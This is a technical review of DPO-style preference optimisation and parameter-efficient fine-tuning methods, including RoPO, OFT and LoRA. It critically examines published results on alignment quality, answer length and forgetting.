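The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, assumes that people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Since Z(x) is the same for both answers, it cancels. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in place of π* gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L_DPO = −log σ(βh)

h = log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

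The margin h is zero at the start and grows as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Training generates no new answers.

The constant β sets how far the model has to move to fit a given preference. If people choose y_w 80% of the time, the model fits that preference when βh = 1.39. The ratio between the two answers' probabilities then has to grow by a factor of about a million with β = 0.1, a common setting, but only about a hundred with β = 0.3.

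This control fails when a preference looks certain. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that fitting a preference of 100% requires an infinite margin, whatever the value of β. Datasets often record a single judgement per pair, so a preference that only 80% of people share can look unanimous. A separate reward model partly avoids the problem because it fits the judgements imperfectly and its rewards stay finite.

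### Suppressing the rejected answer

The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a reference model that gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69. Doubling the preferred answer's probability to 0.8 lowers the loss to 0.66. Halving it from 0.4 to 0.2 while cutting the rejected answer's to 0.0001 lowers the loss further, to 0.43. The other answers, which nobody has judged, then have a combined probability of 0.8, up from 0.5.

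A common explanation is that the preferred answer's probability cannot exceed one, whereas the log-probability of the rejected answer can fall without limit. That ceiling matters less for real answers, because their probabilities are usually far below one. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

Cho and colleagues also argue that the loss becomes very steep as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. However, Rafailov and colleagues derive a gradient in which the two answers' log probabilities have equal and opposite coefficients, so this steepness does not carry over directly to the change in the model's weights.

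In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) tracked the preferred and rejected answers in held-out pairs during DPO. They found that the model became less likely to produce either answer, with a larger drop for the rejected one. Two answers to the same prompt often share wording, so making one less likely can also make the other less likely.

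DPO also makes answers longer. In the same experiments, the average answer of a Mistral-7B model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 open-ended requests, was 70% longer after DPO than after SFT. One DPO model, when asked what to call it, wrote several paragraphs, signed off with "Regards" and added a string of blank lines.

Models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) tend to write longer answers, partly because people tend to prefer longer answers in the training data. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that the loss contributes too, because the margin h between the preferred and rejected answers is calculated by summing a log ratio over every token in each. Suppose training has raised each token's log probability by 0.02 in both answers, and the preferred answer has 300 tokens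 while the rejected one has 100. The margin is then 6 − 2 = 4, entirely because the preferred answer is longer.

To test this, Lu and colleagues took two sets of about 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset. The preferred answer was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. A 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model scored 37.2 on an instruction-following test before preference training and 6.0 after DPO on the set with shorter preferred answers. When trained on the same data with a version of the loss that corrects for length, it scored 33.9. Only the loss differed between these two runs, so the data alone cannot explain the drop.

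### IPO and DPOP

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced, gives the margin a finite target:

L_IPO = (h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the target is 5, so the ratio between the two answers' probabilities should grow by a factor of 148. If it grows further, the loss rises again. Azar and colleagues derived this loss by maximising the probability that people prefer the model's answers, minus a KL penalty. DPO in effect maximises the log odds of that probability, which rise about as much when the probability goes from 99% to 99.9% as when it goes from 50% to 91%. The probability itself cannot exceed one, so the KL penalty still limits how far the model moves even when preferences look certain.

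IPO gives every pair the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this pushes too hard on pairs with nearly equal answers and too little on pairs with a clear difference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO also limits only the ratio between the answers' probabilities, not how far each probability moves. In the example above, probabilities of 0.2 and 0.0003 would meet the target almost exactly, even though the preferred answer has lost half its probability.

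DPO-Positive, or DPOP, protects the preferred answer directly. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever that answer becomes less likely than under the reference model:

L_DPOP = −log σ(β(h − λ · max(0, log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_w|x)))))

DPOP's developers were concerned with pairs that differ by only a few words, where DPO is especially prone to lowering the probabilities of both answers. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), they used values of λ from 5 to 500. The value affects which outcome the loss favours. In the example, halving the preferred answer's probability and cutting the rejected one's to 0.0001 gives a margin of 6.2. With λ = 5, the penalty reduces this to 2.7, which is still higher than the 0.69 from doubling the preferred answer's probability. With λ = 50, the margin would be far below zero. Cho and colleagues point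 out more generally that DPOP's loss can still reach its minimum by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero while the preferred answer's stays well below one.

(A 2026 method in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) is also called DPOP, but it penalises an answer that the reference model generates.)

Cho and colleagues' own remedy limits how much suppressing the rejected answer can increase the margin. They replace that answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of the current and reference models' probabilities. With an equal mixture, this value can't fall below half the reference probability, so suppression adds at most 0.69 to the margin. Any further increase has to come from making the preferred answer more likely.

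### SamPO, LD-DPO and WPO

SamPO, the length correction that Lu and colleagues tested, randomly picks as many tokens from each answer as the shorter one has and computes the margin from those alone. In the example with 300 and 100 tokens, both sums are 2 and the margin is zero. Averaging over all tokens also removes the effect of length, but it did worse in their tests.

LD-DPO, introduced in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), gives less weight to tokens beyond the length of the shorter answer by multiplying their log probabilities by a constant α between 0 and 1. Setting α = 1 gives DPO, and α = 0 ignores the extra tokens. With α = 0.3, the margin in the example falls from 4 to 1.2. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct the best value was 0.5, and results were worse at α = 0, presumably because some of the extra text is useful.

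DPO usually trains on answers that other models wrote. WPO addresses this weakness by weighting the preference pairs to imitate training on the model's own answers. This resembles the on-policy training that protected older abilities in the reinforcement learning experiments, although WPO generates no new answers.

### How RoPO adds a rotation

RoPO, short for weight-rotated preference optimisation, uses the DPO loss unchanged, including its KL penalty. Its results can therefore show whether adding a weight constraint to the penalty helps, but not whether the constraint could replace the penalty.

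In *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024) began with a pilot study of hyperspherical energy, which rises as neurons point in more similar directions. They trained models with DPO at several values of β and added up the absolute changes in energy across layers. This total was generally larger at lower β. At β = 0.1, the energy rose in the middle and upper layers, especially in the attention layers' query and value matrices. The 2025 version adds a comparison with SFT, which lowered the energy in the layers shown, while DPO raised it.

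Yang and colleagues concluded from this that DPO crowds the neurons together, which destroys knowledge held in the angles between them. But a lower β lets the whole model move further from the reference, so almost any measure of change in the weights would probably rise as β falls. Neither version of the study varied the energy on its own to see whether answers became longer or knowledge disappeared.

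To keep the energy fixed, RoPO scales every neuron to length one, rotates all the neurons in a layer together and then gives each a trainable length:

W′ = RŴ · diag(m)

The columns of Ŵ are the scaled neurons, R is the rotation, and m holds the lengths, which start at their original values. Changing these lengths does not affect the energy, as in the OFT variant with trainable factors.

The two versions build R differently. The 2024 version multiplies four sparse matrices made of Givens rotations. The first rotates inputs in the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and the second uses the pairs (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on. The other two use the same pairs but rotate in the opposite direction. The 2025 version keeps the first two matrices and replaces the other two with two Householder reflections.

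The two sparse matrices in the 2025 paper cannot produce every rotation by themselves, although the paper states that they can, because each output of the pair depends on at most four inputs. Even with the four matrices of the 2024 version, each output depends on at most eight. The reflections have no such limit. Removing them lowered a Llama-3-8B model's score on MT-Bench, a test with 80 conversational questions, from 28.3 to 16.8, while removing the sparse rotations lowered it to 22.6.

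### What the ablations tested

For the main experiments, Yang and colleagues trained each model with SFT on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, and then on UltraFeedback preferences. The 2024 version used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the 2025 version added Llama-2-13B. A judge model compared the models' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

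The 2024 version names GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and the 2025 version names GPT-4o, but the Mistral scores for the methods in both versions are the same after rounding. Two different judges are unlikely to produce such similar scores across several methods and three benchmarks, so probably either the later paper reused the earlier scores or one version names the wrong judge.

One of the main measures is a length-weighted win rate, which is the win rate multiplied by the length of GPT-4's answers and divided by the length of the model's. A model that wins equally often with answers half as long gets double the score. On Mistral, RoPO scored 13.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and 24.0 on MT-Bench, compared with 10.2 and 14.8 for DPO. Without the weighting, RoPO appears to have won about as often as DPO on both, with answers 23% and 39% shorter. This is an advantage, since most people would rather read the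 shorter of two equally good answers, but the scores make it look larger than it is. On Llama-2-13B, RoPO won more often than DPO even before the weighting.

The 2024 version removed or changed parts of RoPO to test them, using the same length-weighted score on two models and three benchmarks. Without the trainable lengths, RoPO scored below ordinary DPO on all six measures. On Llama's MT-Bench answers, for example, it scored 16.3, against 20.9 for DPO and 26.2 for full RoPO. Rotation alone was therefore too restrictive in this set-up. Neither version reports a model that trains only the lengths, so it isn't clear how much the rotation contributes to the final score.

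Another variant tested the effect of the angles more directly by applying the rotation on the other side of the weight matrix. This kept the number of trainable values the same but let the angles between neurons change. The variant scored 2.5 points lower on average, which Yang and colleagues take as support for keeping the angles fixed.

A third variant, with the same number of trainable values, replaced the reversed rotations with forward ones and lost an average of 1.9 points. But a reversed rotation by some angle is a forward rotation by the negative of that angle, so both designs can represent exactly the same rotations. If all the angles start at zero, as in the 2025 version, the two designs should also train alike. The 1.9-point difference may then be mostly variation between runs, in which case the earlier 2.5-point difference is weak evidence about the angles.

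The 2025 version also compares RoPO with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that has trainable lengths but does not preserve the angles. On Llama-3-8B, DoRA had a length-controlled win rate of 11.2 on AlpacaEval 2, and RoPO had 13.7. DoRA is a fairer baseline than plain LoRA, but Yang and colleagues report no knowledge tests for it, so it is unclear whether fixed angles help a model with trainable lengths retain what it knew.

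### Alignment quality and retention together

To measure retention, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on eight sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, mostly about common sense and school science. They then gave it SFT and preference training on conversations and tested it on the questions again. The table gives the 2025 results, with length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and average accuracy on the eight question sets.

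| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Question accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question training only | 3.4 | 85.0 |
| DPO | 11.6 | 83.8 |
| IPO | 7.6 | 85.1 |
| DPO with LoRA | 9.4 | 85.0 |
| LD-DPO | 12.9 | 80.6 |
| SamPO | 13.0 | 84.2 |
| WPO | 13.5 | 84.3 |
| RoPO | 13.7 | 85.4 |

RoPO has the best figure in both columns. It leads IPO by 6.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.3 on the questions, and LoRA by 4.3 and 0.4. All three methods kept essentially everything the model had learned from the questions, so RoPO's advantage over the other two is mainly in alignment quality. Its lead over WPO is larger on the questions (1.1 points) than on AlpacaEval 2 (0.2 points). On 805 prompts, a win rate near 13% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so these results do not distinguish RoPO from WPO, SamPO or LD-DPO on alignment quality.

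The two columns may describe different trained models, because RoPO's 13.7 also appears in the ablation results, which seem to come from models that did not receive the question training.

IPO and LoRA may have retained so much because they changed the model less. Yang and colleagues set IPO's constant, which plays the role of β, to 2. In Azar and colleagues' formula, that gives a target margin of only 0.25, or a 28% increase in the ratio between the answers' probabilities, unless the software averages the margin over tokens. They report a single learning rate for LoRA. Varying these settings would show whether either method can reach RoPO's win rate, and how much accuracy it would lose in the process.

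The question scores also measure both knowledge and answer format. Yang and colleagues noticed that some models wrote out the content of an option instead of naming it, or replied that they didn't know. R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO, averaged 70.4% but scored only 25.3% on a set of yes-or-no questions. A model that had merely forgotten the facts would score about 50% by guessing.

One row of these results is unreliable. The 2024 version lists eight accuracies and an average of 81.4 for ORPO, a method that trains without a reference model, and the 2025 version lists the same numbers, after rounding, for DPOP. At least one label must be wrong, so the table above omits this row, which can't be used to judge either method's retention.

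In a second retention test, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on mathematics and measured how much it retained of school science and everyday common sense. Even DPO caused little forgetting, losing 1.7 points on science and 0.3 on common sense while raising the mathematics score from 75.1 to 77.3. RoPO reached the same mathematics score and lost 0.2 points on science and nothing on common sense. IPO also lost 0.2 points on science but reached only 76.0 on mathematics. In this test RoPO did combine DPO's gain with IPO's retention, though the differences are small.

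### Whether modified objectives cost alignment

Both versions of the RoPO paper justify a weight constraint by arguing that changes to the objective reduce overfitting but weaken alignment. IPO's result on Mistral supports this, with a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 5.0, compared with 9.7 for DPO. Raising DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.3 also lowered the score, to 8.1, and DPOP scored 8.4.

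The argument does not hold for SamPO and LD-DPO, which the 2024 version did not test. In the 2025 version's Mistral results, SamPO reached 11.2 and LD-DPO 10.8 on AlpacaEval 2, both above DPO. Their length-weighted scores on MT-Bench were 22.1 and 20.6, compared with 14.8 for DPO. On Arena-Hard, SamPO was slightly ahead of DPO and LD-DPO slightly behind. With Llama-2-13B, both methods scored below DPO on the length-controlled measure but above it on most of the others. Correcting for length does not always help, since R-DPO, which penalises length, reached only 8.2 on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral. But the SamPO and LD-DPO results show that changing the objective can improve alignment quality.

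Lu and colleagues found the same for SamPO on other models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 32.0 with SamPO and 23.2 with DPO. Thirty annotators checked answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and accepted 78.2% after SamPO and 72.0% after DPO.

The measured size of such gains depends on who runs the comparison. Liu and colleagues found that LD-DPO improved on DPO by 4.2 points, while Yang and colleagues found an improvement of 1.3 points, although both teams trained Llama-3-8B on the same sequence of UltraChat and UltraFeedback. Liu and colleagues also ranked SamPO above WPO, Yang and colleagues ranked it below, and each team found its own method best. The teams used different judges and probably put different amounts of effort into tuning each method.

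The same caution applies to RoPO, because one group produced both versions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they applied it only to the query and value matrices and tested few models, none larger than 13 billion parameters. Their retention tests use only multiple-choice questions, which can hide losses in longer written answers, and include no harmful requests, so they do not show whether RoPO preserves refusals.

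## Learning and forgetting at similar parameter budgets

The RoPO comparison tested most methods at a single setting. It would be fairer to run each method at several strengths and plot how much the model learns against how much it forgets. A result is on the Pareto frontier of this plot if no other result improves one measure without making the other worse.

### Penalties, LoRA and weight averaging on one plot

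Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) drew plots of this kind for preference training in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. The alignment tax is the loss of ability that comes with training a model to match human preferences. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B with SFT on conversations, then on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In their main method, the model writes 32 answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the model trains on the chosen answers before writing new ones. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

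They tried several remedies on this model. Two were penalties on the distance between the weights and their starting values, one using absolute differences and the other the squared differences of L2-SP. A third penalised changes in the model's output probabilities. They also tried LoRA, stopping early, a moving average of the weights during training, and a simple average of the weights before and after preference training:

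θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ is the model before preference training and θ₁ is the model after it. Every remedy reduced both the tax and the reward, but the simple average had a better trade-off than nearly all the others.

Part of its advantage is that α can be changed after training, so one run gives the whole curve, while each new penalty strength needs another run. Lin and colleagues tried five strengths for each weight penalty and three for the penalty on outputs. They searched for a good learning rate for the main training method but report no separate search for each remedy, so better settings might narrow the gap for some of the others.

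The LoRA results show that the placement of trainable parameters matters more than their number. LoRA needed rank 512 to reach a reasonable reward with adapters only on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, but rank 16 was enough when the attention layers had adapters too.

Averaging also did better than a KL penalty in a separate test with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. A larger penalty reduced forgetting but lowered reward more than averaging did. Lin and colleagues could not test penalties weaker than 0.05 because training collapsed. They also tried mixing in pretraining text, up to four times as much as the preference data, which beat averaging on reading comprehension but not on common sense or translation. Even that much text was a tiny fraction of the model's 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining data, so it may not have covered some abilities.

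α can also vary by layer. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the lowest third of the layers, both the reward and the older abilities improved. They then split the network into three groups of layers and chose a separate α for each, keeping their mean fixed. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, this raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 8.1% to 9.3%. The increase in win rate could be due to chance, but there is no sign that averaging reduced alignment quality.

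They recommend α = 0.2, which by their formula keeps only a fifth of the change from preference training. It would be surprising if this caused no loss of alignment quality, so the plots may instead use α for the older model's share.

### What PEFT-Arena measures

PEFT-Arena, the benchmark from Huang and colleagues, covers a wider range of weight constraints, including OFT. It does not test objective penalties, so it cannot show whether OFT retains more than L2-SP or a KL penalty would. It also does not test safety. Two of its authors, Zeju Qiu and Weiyang Liu, helped develop OFT.

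Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which had only been pretrained, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. For SFT, they trained each model on 50,000 mathematics problems or 23,000 medical questions, with four passes through the data. The target score is an average over three sets of competition-style problems for mathematics and over eleven tests for medicine. Their measure of retention, the general score, averages three tests: IFEval for following instructions, Natural Questions for short factual answers, and BIG-Bench Hard for reasoning.

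The adapter sizes were chosen to give the methods similar numbers of trainable parameters, which depend on block size for OFT and rank for LoRA. The table shows changes in percentage points after Qwen was trained on mathematics. The last column averages the changes on the two general tests other than Natural Questions.

| Method | Trainable parameters | Target | General | Without Natural Questions |
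|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7.6 billion | +15.33 | −12.74 | −7.0 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 10.1 million | +7.03 | −5.31 | −4.5 |
| OFT, blocks of 16 | 8.5 million | +7.03 | −4.39 | −2.5 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 million | +7.17 | −7.75 | −6.8 |
| KeepLoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 million | +5.23 | −3.22 | −1.8 |
| OFT, blocks of 32 | 17.6 million | +11.63 | −2.60 | −3.1 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40.4 million | +9.57 | −12.06 | −6.8 |
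| OFT, blocks of 64 | 35.7 million | +10.93 | −11.00 | −4.7 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 80.7 million | +10.07 | −8.76 | −6.8 |
| OFT, blocks of 128 | 71.9 million | +12.47 | −9.99 | −5.7 |

Full fine-tuning learned the most and forgot the most in this table. At about 20 million parameters, OFT gained 4.5 more points on mathematics than LoRA and lost 5.2 fewer points on the general tests. KeepLoRA, which avoids the strongest directions of the base weights, retained almost as much as OFT but learned less than half as much. PiSSA, which trains those strongest directions, gained 9.23 points and lost 22.19.

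OFT's lead over LoRA was much smaller at the other sizes. At about 10 million parameters, the two learned equally well and differed by less than a point in retention. At the largest size, OFT learned more but forgot slightly more.

Most of this unevenness comes from Natural Questions. Qwen scored 26.4 on it before fine-tuning, 24.7 after OFT with blocks of 32, and only 2.8 with blocks of 64. With LoRA, the score fell to 3.8 at rank 16 but only to 13.8 at rank 32. Knowledge is unlikely to disappear and return like this as an adapter grows. More likely, some models learned from the mathematics data to write long solutions and then failed to give the short answer the test expects, perhaps because they reached the test's limit of 1,024 tokens.

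The case for OFT is, if anything, stronger when Natural Questions is excluded. OFT then forgot 1.1 to 3.6 points less than LoRA across all four sizes, while learning at least as much. Its forgetting also grew steadily with block size, so blocks of 32 no longer look exceptional.

Huang and colleagues ran six further tests on some of the models, covering programming, common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. The four OFT models averaged 58.2 to 60.9, compared with 57.8 for full fine-tuning and 55.9 for LoRA at rank 4. These results are consistent with the earlier ones, but without scores for the base model we cannot tell how much each model lost during fine-tuning.

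Hugging Face's *PEFT method comparison* measures forgetting in a way that depends less on answer format. It trains models on mathematics and checks how their loss on a sample of Wikipedia text changes, which does not require them to produce short answers. However, this measure could miss damage to instruction following.

### Medicine, the smaller model and reinforcement learning

OFT also did better than LoRA when Qwen was fine-tuned on medicine. With a block size of 32, OFT gained 2.3 points on medicine and lost 4.6 on the general tests, while LoRA at rank 8 gained 1.6 and lost 10.9. KeepLoRA lost nothing on the general tests, but its medical score fell by 0.8 points. Full fine-tuning gained 7.3 points on medicine and lost 12.6 on the general tests.

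Llama's results were worse for nearly every method. The table gives scores instead of changes because the paper lists two different general scores for the starting model.

| Method | Mathematics | General after mathematics | Medicine | General after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 27.8 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 53.0 or 56.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 33.9 | 39.8 | 44.3 | 26.0 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 24.1 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 28.0 |
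| KeepLoRA, rank 8 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 41.3 | 39.5 |
| OFT, blocks of 16 | 29.4 | 41.1 | 39.2 | 41.0 |
| OFT, blocks of 32 | 30.6 | 40.7 | 39.5 | 40.5 |
| OFT, blocks of 128 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 42.2 | 34.3 |
| IA3 | 29.7 | 45.7 | 39.1 | 45.7 |
| VeRA | 28.8 | 46.8 | 40.7 | 48.9 |

IA3 and VeRA train far fewer parameters. IA3 multiplies some of the model's activations by trained factors, and VeRA trains scaling factors for frozen random matrices. On mathematics, IA3 beat OFT with blocks of 16 on both learning and forgetting, with less than a seventh as many trainable parameters. Full fine-tuning beat OFT with blocks of 128 on both measures. On medicine, VeRA beat the two smaller versions of OFT on both measures.

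These small methods were not reliable either. When Qwen was trained on medicine, VeRA lowered its medical score by 17.9 points and IA3 by 16.3, although both kept its general ability.

Of the 17 parameter-efficient settings tried on Llama with medical data, 15 lowered the medical score. Comparing learning with forgetting is of limited use when training makes the model worse at the task it is meant to learn. Llama had already had instruction training, and these settings or this data may have suited it badly.

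OFT's advantage over LoRA was more consistent than its advantage over the other methods. The benchmark has 16 pairs of OFT and LoRA runs with similar parameter budgets across both models and both subjects. OFT did at least as well as LoRA on both measures in 13 pairs, and each method led on one measure in the other three.

Answer format affects the Llama results too. WinoGrande is a common-sense test with two options, so guessing gives about 50%. After training on mathematics, Llama scored 12.7% with full fine-tuning, 12.2% with LoRA at rank 8, 22.9% with OFT in blocks of 16 and 57.5% with VeRA. The first three scores are so far below chance that they suggest the models often failed to give an answer that could be scored. Users would still notice this failure, but it does not show that the models had lost their common sense.

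The evaluation itself also varies. Llama's two scores before fine-tuning differ mainly because its BIG-Bench Hard score is 49.8 in one place and 59.3 in another. Differences of a few points between methods are therefore weak evidence, particularly since each method was trained only once per setting.

Under reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers and tends to cause less forgetting, the methods' results were much closer. On Qwen mathematics, full fine-tuning gained 12.3 points, OFT 12.6 and LoRA 11.6, and all three raised the general score by 1.3 to 1.9 points. An earlier version of the paper by Huang and colleagues reported target scores of 48.4 for OFT and 46.1 for LoRA, while the later version reports 47.9 and 46.9. The gap more than halved, so it is probably too small to rank the two methods.

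The gap was larger after reinforcement learning on medicine, where LoRA lost 4.2 points of general ability and OFT lost none. This gap came entirely from Natural Questions, where LoRA scored 11.1 and OFT 26.5. LoRA was two points ahead of OFT on following instructions and level with it on reasoning. On Llama, all three methods raised the medical score by more than three points, and OFT had the lowest general score after training on mathematics.

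Longer training also reduced how many problems a model could solve in repeated attempts. When Huang and colleagues extended reinforcement learning on mathematics from 200 to 500 steps, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by an average of 4.9 points with full fine-tuning, 2.9 with LoRA and 1.5 with OFT across three test sets. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose. One of the test sets has only 30 problems, and OFT's lead over LoRA on that set is one problem.

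### One learning rate for every adapter

Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 for every parameter-efficient method in SFT and 0.00005 for full fine-tuning, and they report no search for better values. The same rate can change the model by very different amounts under different methods, because a step in LoRA changes two matrices whose product is added to the weights, while a step in OFT changes the numbers that define a rotation. If 0.0002 is high for LoRA and about right for OFT, LoRA will forget more for that reason alone.

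Learning rate and batch size could affect retention enough to matter when comparing LoRA and OFT. In Joshi and colleagues' comparison of two SFT runs, changing only these settings shifted retention by more than the 5.15 points that separate LoRA and OFT at about 20 million parameters. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* presents a method that adjusts the learning rate during training. The method reduced forgetting by 93% on average compared with ordinary SFT, with similar accuracy on the new task.

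In the same experiments, a lower learning rate on a standard schedule reduced forgetting, but the model did not learn the new task well enough. *Forgetting in Language Models* similarly found that low learning rates can reduce forgetting but need many more training steps. A fair test would therefore vary both the learning rate and the length of training for each method and compare the resulting curves.

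### Comparing the shape of internal activations

To find out why some methods forget less, Huang and colleagues compared the base and fine-tuned models' activations on the same general questions. They wanted to separate harmless changes from harmful ones. If fine-tuning rotates all of a layer's activations together, the distances and angles between examples stay the same, and later layers could in principle undo the rotation. If it instead moves some examples closer together and others further apart, information may be lost.

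The Procrustes residual measures what remains after the best possible rotation:

residual = min ‖X₁R − X₀‖ / ‖X₀‖, over all orthogonal R

Each row of X₀ holds the base model's activations for one example, and X₁ holds those of the fine-tuned model. Both are first shifted so that their average is zero, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A second measure, linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), is a similarity score between zero and one:

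CKA = ‖X₀ᵀX₁‖² / (‖X₀ᵀX₀‖ · ‖X₁ᵀX₁‖)

Suppose four examples have the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If fine-tuning rotates them all by 90 degrees, the residual is zero and CKA is one. If it doubles the second coordinate instead, no rotation can restore the original shape, so the residual rises to 0.71 and CKA falls to 0.86. If it doubles both coordinates, the residual rises to one, but CKA stays at one because it is unaffected by uniform changes of scale.

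Across 20 models trained with SFT, with measurements taken at eight places in the network, forgetting had a correlation of 0.71 with the residual and −0.76 with CKA. A third measure, which compares the angles between pairs of examples, correlated more weakly with forgetting, at 0.49. OFT does not guarantee a small residual, because it rotates a layer's inputs and the weights then stretch the rotated inputs by different amounts in different directions.

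PiSSA has a strong influence on these correlations. At one of the eight places, the averages for each method were:

| Method | Procrustes residual | CKA | Points forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFT | 0.128 | 0.934 | 7.8 |
| LoRA | 0.181 | 0.856 | 16.0 |
| MiLoRA | 0.164 | 0.865 | 16.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.164 | 0.865 | 17.3 |
| PiSSA | 0.438 | 0.440 | 34.6 |

OFT is the best and PiSSA the worst on both measures. Among the other three methods, LoRA had the most distorted activations but forgot the least. The rank correlation, which limits the effect of extreme values, is only 0.57 for the residual, though it is still −0.71 for CKA. The eight measurements from each model share a single forgetting score, so there are only 20 independent cases.

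These measures still did better than the amount of movement. Huang and colleagues calculated how far the weight update ΔW shifted one layer's outputs on general questions:

drift = average of ‖ΔWh‖² / average of ‖W₀h‖²

where h is the layer's input in the base model and W₀ is its original weight matrix. The average drift was 0.0078 for OFT and 0.0012 for LoRA, yet the OFT models forgot less, by 11.2 points to 15.7. Across 68 models, drift had a correlation of only 0.35 with forgetting. OFT therefore did not retain more simply by changing this layer less.

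None of this shows that distorted activations cause the forgetting. The general questions came from the same three tests used to measure forgetting, so the link might be weaker for other abilities. A stronger test would be to penalise the distortion during training, much as LDIFS penalises the distance between activations, and check whether forgetting falls.

### Scaling back a finished update

After training, a developer can also reduce forgetting by keeping only part of the change in the weights. Huang and colleagues did this for LoRA and full fine-tuning by taking a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned weights, where α is the fraction of the change kept.

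A simple model shows why this can help. Suppose the loss on the new task is a parabola with its lowest point at the fine-tuned weights, and the loss on older tasks is a parabola with its lowest point at the base weights. At a fraction α of the way, the model has

share of the gain = 1 − (1 − α)²

share of the forgetting = α²

At α = 0.8, the model keeps 96% of the gain with 64% of the forgetting. At α = 0.5, it keeps 75% of the gain with 25% of the forgetting. The last part of the path adds little to the new skill but causes much of the forgetting. Real losses are not exact parabolas, but Huang and colleagues saw the same general pattern, with most of the gain coming early on the path and most of the forgetting late.

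L2-SP and scaling back the fine-tuning update both move each weight only part of the way to the value it would reach without a penalty. Scaling back moves every weight by the same fraction of that distance, while L2-SP moves a weight by a larger fraction if the new task depends on it more.

For OFT, averaging would produce weights that are not rotations of the original. Huang and colleagues therefore scale the skew-symmetric matrix Q instead, much as LoCO does, replacing it with √α·Q. The table shows the results for Qwen on mathematics with blocks of 32.

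| α | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 35.30 | 46.97 |
| 0.1 | 43.10 | 48.21 |
| 0.3 | 45.77 | 48.64 |
| 0.4 | 48.10 | 47.53 |
| 0.5 | 46.63 | 46.93 |
| 0.7 | 47.40 | 45.28 |
| 0.9 | 45.00 | 44.32 |
| 1 (final model) | 46.93 | 44.37 |

At 0.4, the model scored higher than the final one on both measures, by 1.2 points on mathematics and 3.2 on the general tests. The general improvement is fairly convincing because the score also recovered at the neighbouring points. The mathematics gain is less convincing because the score was lower at both 0.3 and 0.5, and at 0.9 it was almost two points below the final model's, which suggests that changes of this size are noise. Scaling back probably did little harm to mathematical ability, but it may not have improved it.

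The value 0.4 is also ambiguous, because the earlier version from Huang and colleagues reports the same scores at 0.4 but multiplies Q by α instead of its square root. If the full rotation were 30 degrees, the earlier rule would turn the weights by 12 degrees and the later one by 19. Anyone copying the setting is better off trying several values, which the earlier paper recommends anyway because the best value varies with the training.

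Huang and colleagues also tried the straight-line path for OFT and got worse results, which they take as evidence that the path should consist of rotations. But the scores on this path barely changed, staying between 43.9 and 44.6 on mathematics and between 43.6 and 44.5 on the general tests for every α from 0.1 to 0.9. At 0.1 the weights are nine-tenths of the way back to the base model, so the general score should be closer to 47. The two kinds of path also hardly differ for small rotations. For a rotation of 10 degrees, the midpoint of the straight line shrinks inputs by only 0.4%. The flat scores need another explanation, possibly a fault in the experiment.

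Stopping training early gives a different result from scaling back. During training, general ability tended to fall first and mathematics improved later, but the order was reversed on the path back from the finished model. Lin and colleagues also found that averaging gave a better trade-off than stopping early. These results make sense if early steps include large changes that later steps partly correct.

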